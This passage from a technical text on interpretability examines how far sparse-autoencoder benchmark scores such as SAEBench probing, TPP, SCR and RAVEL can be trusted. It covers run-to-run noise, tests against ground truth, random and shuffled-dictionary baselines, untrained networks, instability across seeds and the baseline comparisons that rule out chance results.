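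Direction overlap remains unknown in every row because measuring it requires the true directions. Co-occurrence is easier to add because it needs only a second set of labels. For example, a detection test could include novels and contracts in both French and English, and report recall for "French" separately for novels and contracts. A region for French contracts would have recall near 1 on contracts and near 0 on novels. Averaging over all French texts would partly hide this failure.

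## How far the scores can be trusted

A reliable score for discovery methods should rise with the true quality of the result in cases where the truth is known. It should stay the same under a new random seed and improve as training proceeds. It should also distinguish between similar methods, because most proposed improvements are small. David Chanin checked the most widely used SAE scores against these requirements in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Other researchers have asked whether random dictionaries and untrained networks score just as well.

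### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (2025) is a collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Besides reconstruction error, Chanin audited six of its measures:

- *Sparse probing* picks the $k$ latents that best distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new texts. It uses five datasets.
- *Sae-probes*, a later variant of sparse probing, uses 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully.
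- *Automated interpretation* asks one language model to describe a latent from its strongest examples and another to predict, from the description, which other texts activate it.
- *RAVEL* is the task about facts on cities from the previous section.
- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier and compares the damage there with the damage to the others.
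- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) trains a classifier for one concept, such as a profession, on data where a second concept, such as gender, always accompanies it. It then removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much this helps on balanced data.

SCR bears most directly on overlap, because it tests whether an SAE can separate two concepts that co-occur.

### Noise between runs

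Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's seed. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and reads layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Relative noise is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean.

| Measure | Mean | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
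| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is the smallest gap between single runs on two SAEs that would be significant at the 5% level. With $s$ for the standard deviation over the five runs,

$$\Delta^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s.$$

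The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier $t_{0.025,4}$ is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3s$ with three runs and $1.5s$ with five, by the audit's formula. The audit's text gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are too low. A smaller SAE for the same layer, with about 16,000 latents, averaged 0.138 on TPP at $N=50$, against 0.094 for the larger one. That gap of 0.044 is too small to establish with single runs, but five-run averages are enough.

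Noise measured relative to the score looks too large for TPP, whose scores are close to zero, and too small for accuracies, which are around 0.5 even when a classifier guesses. It is better to compare the noise with the differences between SAEs.

### Scores during training and between similar SAEs

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular checkpoints. Most measures improved with training, but TPP and SCR often fell. Both fell for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more. At the standard setting of $N=10$, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger decline totals about 0.09 over the whole run, three times the smallest reliable difference.

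Chanin tested how well each measure separates these four SAEs by dividing the spread in their scores by the jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretation. But a high ratio does not make a measure valid, since the design with the best reconstruction had the worst F1 on artificial activations.

A harder test used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each version from three seeds and split the variation in every score among version, training seed and checkpoint. The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Four were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and the combined RAVEL score.

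Nine of the 34 scores had a different winner for each seed. As Chanin notes, this would happen 38% of the time if winners were chosen at random, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. The small share of variation due to the version is better evidence against the scores.

The measures also rank the SAEs differently. Chanin ranked the SAEs by each measure and computed the rank correlation between every pair of rankings. The average was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even the 0.44 overstates the agreement, because some pairs are the same test with a different $k$ or $N$. The 0.08 could be low because the similar SAEs are about equally good, in which case there is no true order to recover. Either way, a small lead on one measure is weak evidence that an SAE is better.

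### Agreement with known features

SynthSAEBench, the generator of sparse sums described earlier, made it possible to compare some of these measures with the ground truth. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on its activations and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Automated interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither has been tested this way.

The SAEs had room for only the 4,096 most frequent features. The rarer features served as a negative control, since a score for features that an SAE does not represent should not correlate with the SAE's quality. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the mean correlation coefficient.

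| Measure | Frequent features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, $k=16$ | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, $k=16$ | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.65 | not possible |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | not possible |

The combined features imitate human concepts that cover several of the network's features. For example, "the letter L" might cover one feature for a capital L and another for a small one.

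Sparse probing does well here, with two limits. At $k=16$, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their mean correlation coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the measure stops distinguishing SAEs long before they are perfect. It also follows F1 less closely, because the classifier can learn its own threshold and so compensate for a latent that fires too often.

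At the standard setting of $N=10$, TPP scores had no relation to quality on the features TPP should measure, and some relation to quality on those it should not. SCR at $N=10$ ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect dictionary that Chanin added, which contained the true directions and returned the true strengths. SCR's results had looked respectable before that addition.

A likely reason is that $N$ is too large for a good dictionary. If one or two latents represent the unwanted concept exactly, removing ten latents also removes at least eight others, some of which may matter for the concept the classifier should keep. A poor dictionary spreads the unwanted concept over many latents, so removing ten does less damage to the other concept. The same effect would explain the negative correlation at $N=500$ and could explain why scores fall as training improves an SAE.

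Chanin also varied the generator. The correlation between SCR at $N=10$ and quality was 0.90 when the features' strengths varied more, and −0.10 when features fired more often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is zero, so the difference between the two figures is weaker evidence than it appears. The audit's other results more strongly support its advice to avoid SCR and TPP. Without SCR, SAEBench lacks its most direct test of co-occurring concepts.

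### Broken and random dictionaries

Another check is to score dictionaries that are deliberately bad. Chanin made two degraded copies of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so every latent fired as before but had the wrong direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0 of about 125.

| Measure | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
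|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretation cannot detect the shuffled decoder, because they depend only on when latents fire. A high score on either is therefore no evidence that steering along a latent's direction would work. The random SAE scores worse than the trained SAE on every metric, but its probing accuracy is still far above 0.5. It achieves roughly two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

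*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar comparison with dictionaries that are only partly random. Its researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B while restricting what training could change. One baseline had a random decoder that never moved, and another had a random encoder that never moved. In a third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK:

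| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE that stayed close to its initialization scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores cannot be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

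The results support a weaker claim. The published summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, but no single baseline matched it on every test. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and RAVEL. Because there were only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is not evidence that the methods perform equally well.

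Most of the RAVEL results outside this layer carry little information. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5.

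The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. An SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, and Chanin's shuffled decoder shows that probing depends only on the encoder. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its initial value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature orthogonal to that initial value. That would be a poor match, but with a freely trained encoder the latent could still detect the feature well.

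Another objection is that latents may be meaningful only in groups. The researchers answer that people label and steer single latents, so such a dictionary would not support its main uses. They also point to five-latent probing, where the best baseline trailed the trained SAE by only 3–8%. The gap in the table is larger when measured from the guessing level of 0.5, since the random decoder loses 15% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The researchers say they are criticizing the scores, not rejecting SAEs.

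### Untrained networks

Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary tests what the SAE has learned, while training an SAE on an untrained network tests whether its score depends on what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents per SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens had activated them.

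In the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. They were near chance in a control where each token's input was fresh random noise, so not every SAE scores well on this test. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which similar scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks.

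A random network still has something for an SAE to find. Suppose a token's input vector is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where $z$ says which properties apply to the word. A random layer with weights $W$ then produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which is the same sparse code along new directions. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues the sparse structure also seemed to survive a small random network with ReLUs. An SAE that finds a latent for the word "contract" in such a network is correct about the activations. The mistake would be to credit the network with having learned the concept.

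Heap and colleagues found one statistic that does separate trained networks from random ones. They computed the entropy of each latent's firing over different tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, as expected if later layers hold more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random networks. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy is informative only when the latents' descriptions also score well.

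The paper's result concerns averages over latents, which can hide a minority of latents that reflect learned computation. The paper does not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

### Different seeds, different latents

Repeating a test on one SAE doesn't show whether a second SAE would contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE offers a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

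A year earlier, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described its training runs as robust after comparing two seeds. Both findings can be true, because dictionaries with different latents can have nearly the same reconstruction error and sparsity.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* partly answers the criticism. It estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear.

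For example, suppose an SAE covers the circle formed by the days of the week with three latents 120 degrees apart, and a second run learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees. Every latent then has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so a matching test would classify all three as unstable. But the latents from both runs span the same plane, so a comparison of subspaces would give a score of 1.

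Finding the same latent across seeds also doesn't prove that it matches a real concept. Hedging, where a latent mixes two correlated concepts, arises from the reconstruction error itself, so the same mixed latent should appear under every seed.

### Choosing the best of many latents

Many scores report the best latent for each concept, and the best of many candidates looks good even if all of them are useless. Take 100 texts, half of them French, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents that fire at random on half of the texts. Each latent has an expected accuracy of 0.5, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$. The largest of 16,384 independent draws typically lies about 3.95 standard deviations above the mean, so

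$$\text{best accuracy} \approx 0.5 + 3.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.70.$$

A method that offers only 256 candidates, like PCA in the ADE20K comparison, would reach an accuracy of about 0.64 by chance. The larger dictionary would therefore appear better, although neither contains any information. With 1,000 texts, the accuracies fall to 0.56 for the larger dictionary and 0.54 for the smaller one. Real latents inflate accuracy less because they are correlated and usually sparse. A latent that fires on one text in 100 can change the accuracy by at most one percentage point.

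Researchers can correct for this by choosing the latent on one set of texts and scoring it on another. A useless latent that wins the selection then scores 0.5 on average, but the selection can still miss a better latent. Suppose the dictionary also contains one real French latent with a true accuracy of 0.65. It outscores every useless latent only about one time in six when the selection set has 100 texts, but almost every time when it has 1,000. A low held-out score after selection on a small set may therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong latent.

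Testing on held-out data does not remove every advantage of a larger dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. Some of these matches also hold on new texts, because the latent's direction happens to align partly with the concept's. In 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with any given direction. If two populations, each spread equally in every direction, have a $d'$ of 5, projecting them onto that best random direction leaves a $d'$ of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.64. Measuring how much of a score comes from chance alignment requires a random dictionary of the same size.

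### Which comparisons to run

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a good score, so none can replace the others.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | The concept was already present in the input |
| Random or frozen dictionary | A dictionary of this size would score well without learning |
| Shuffled labels | The best latent was lucky |
| Decoys of the same size | Any group of this size or frequency would do |
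| Supervised probe | The activations do not contain the concept in a readable form |

In the **shuffled-label** test, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the texts and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of the best latent. Doing this many times gives the range of scores that chance produces. The researcher should shuffle labels between whole documents, because tokens from the same document resemble each other, and shuffling labels token by token would understate how high scores can get by chance.

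When concepts co-occur, the shuffling test needs to be stricter. Suppose half of the texts are legal, and 80% of the legal texts but only 20% of the non-legal texts are French. A latent that detects only "legal" then has an accuracy of 0.8 as a detector of French. Shuffling the French labels across all texts lowers the accuracy to 0.5, so the latent seems to detect French. But if the researcher shuffles the labels separately within the legal and non-legal texts, the accuracy stays at 0.8. The latent evidently carries no information about French beyond what "legal" provides.

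**Decoys** must match the discovery in every property that could raise the score by itself. For a cluster, those properties are its size and, as the decoy test on Qwen showed, the number of candidates its examples are drawn from. For a latent, the property is how often it fires. Chanin's random SAE follows this rule because its threshold gives it the same L0 as the trained SAE.

A **supervised probe** supplies the upper end of the scale. On sae-probes, the trained SAE scored 0.881 and the random one 0.745. If a probe on the full activations reached, say, 0.95, the trained SAE would have covered

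$$\frac{0.881 - 0.745}{0.95 - 0.745} \approx 0.66$$

of the distance from a random dictionary to a classifier that knows the labels. The same 0.881 would be a much weaker result beside a random score of 0.87. Chanin's audit cites a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, even with few examples, noisy labels or a shift between training and test data. Those are conditions in which a good dictionary of concepts might have been expected to help.
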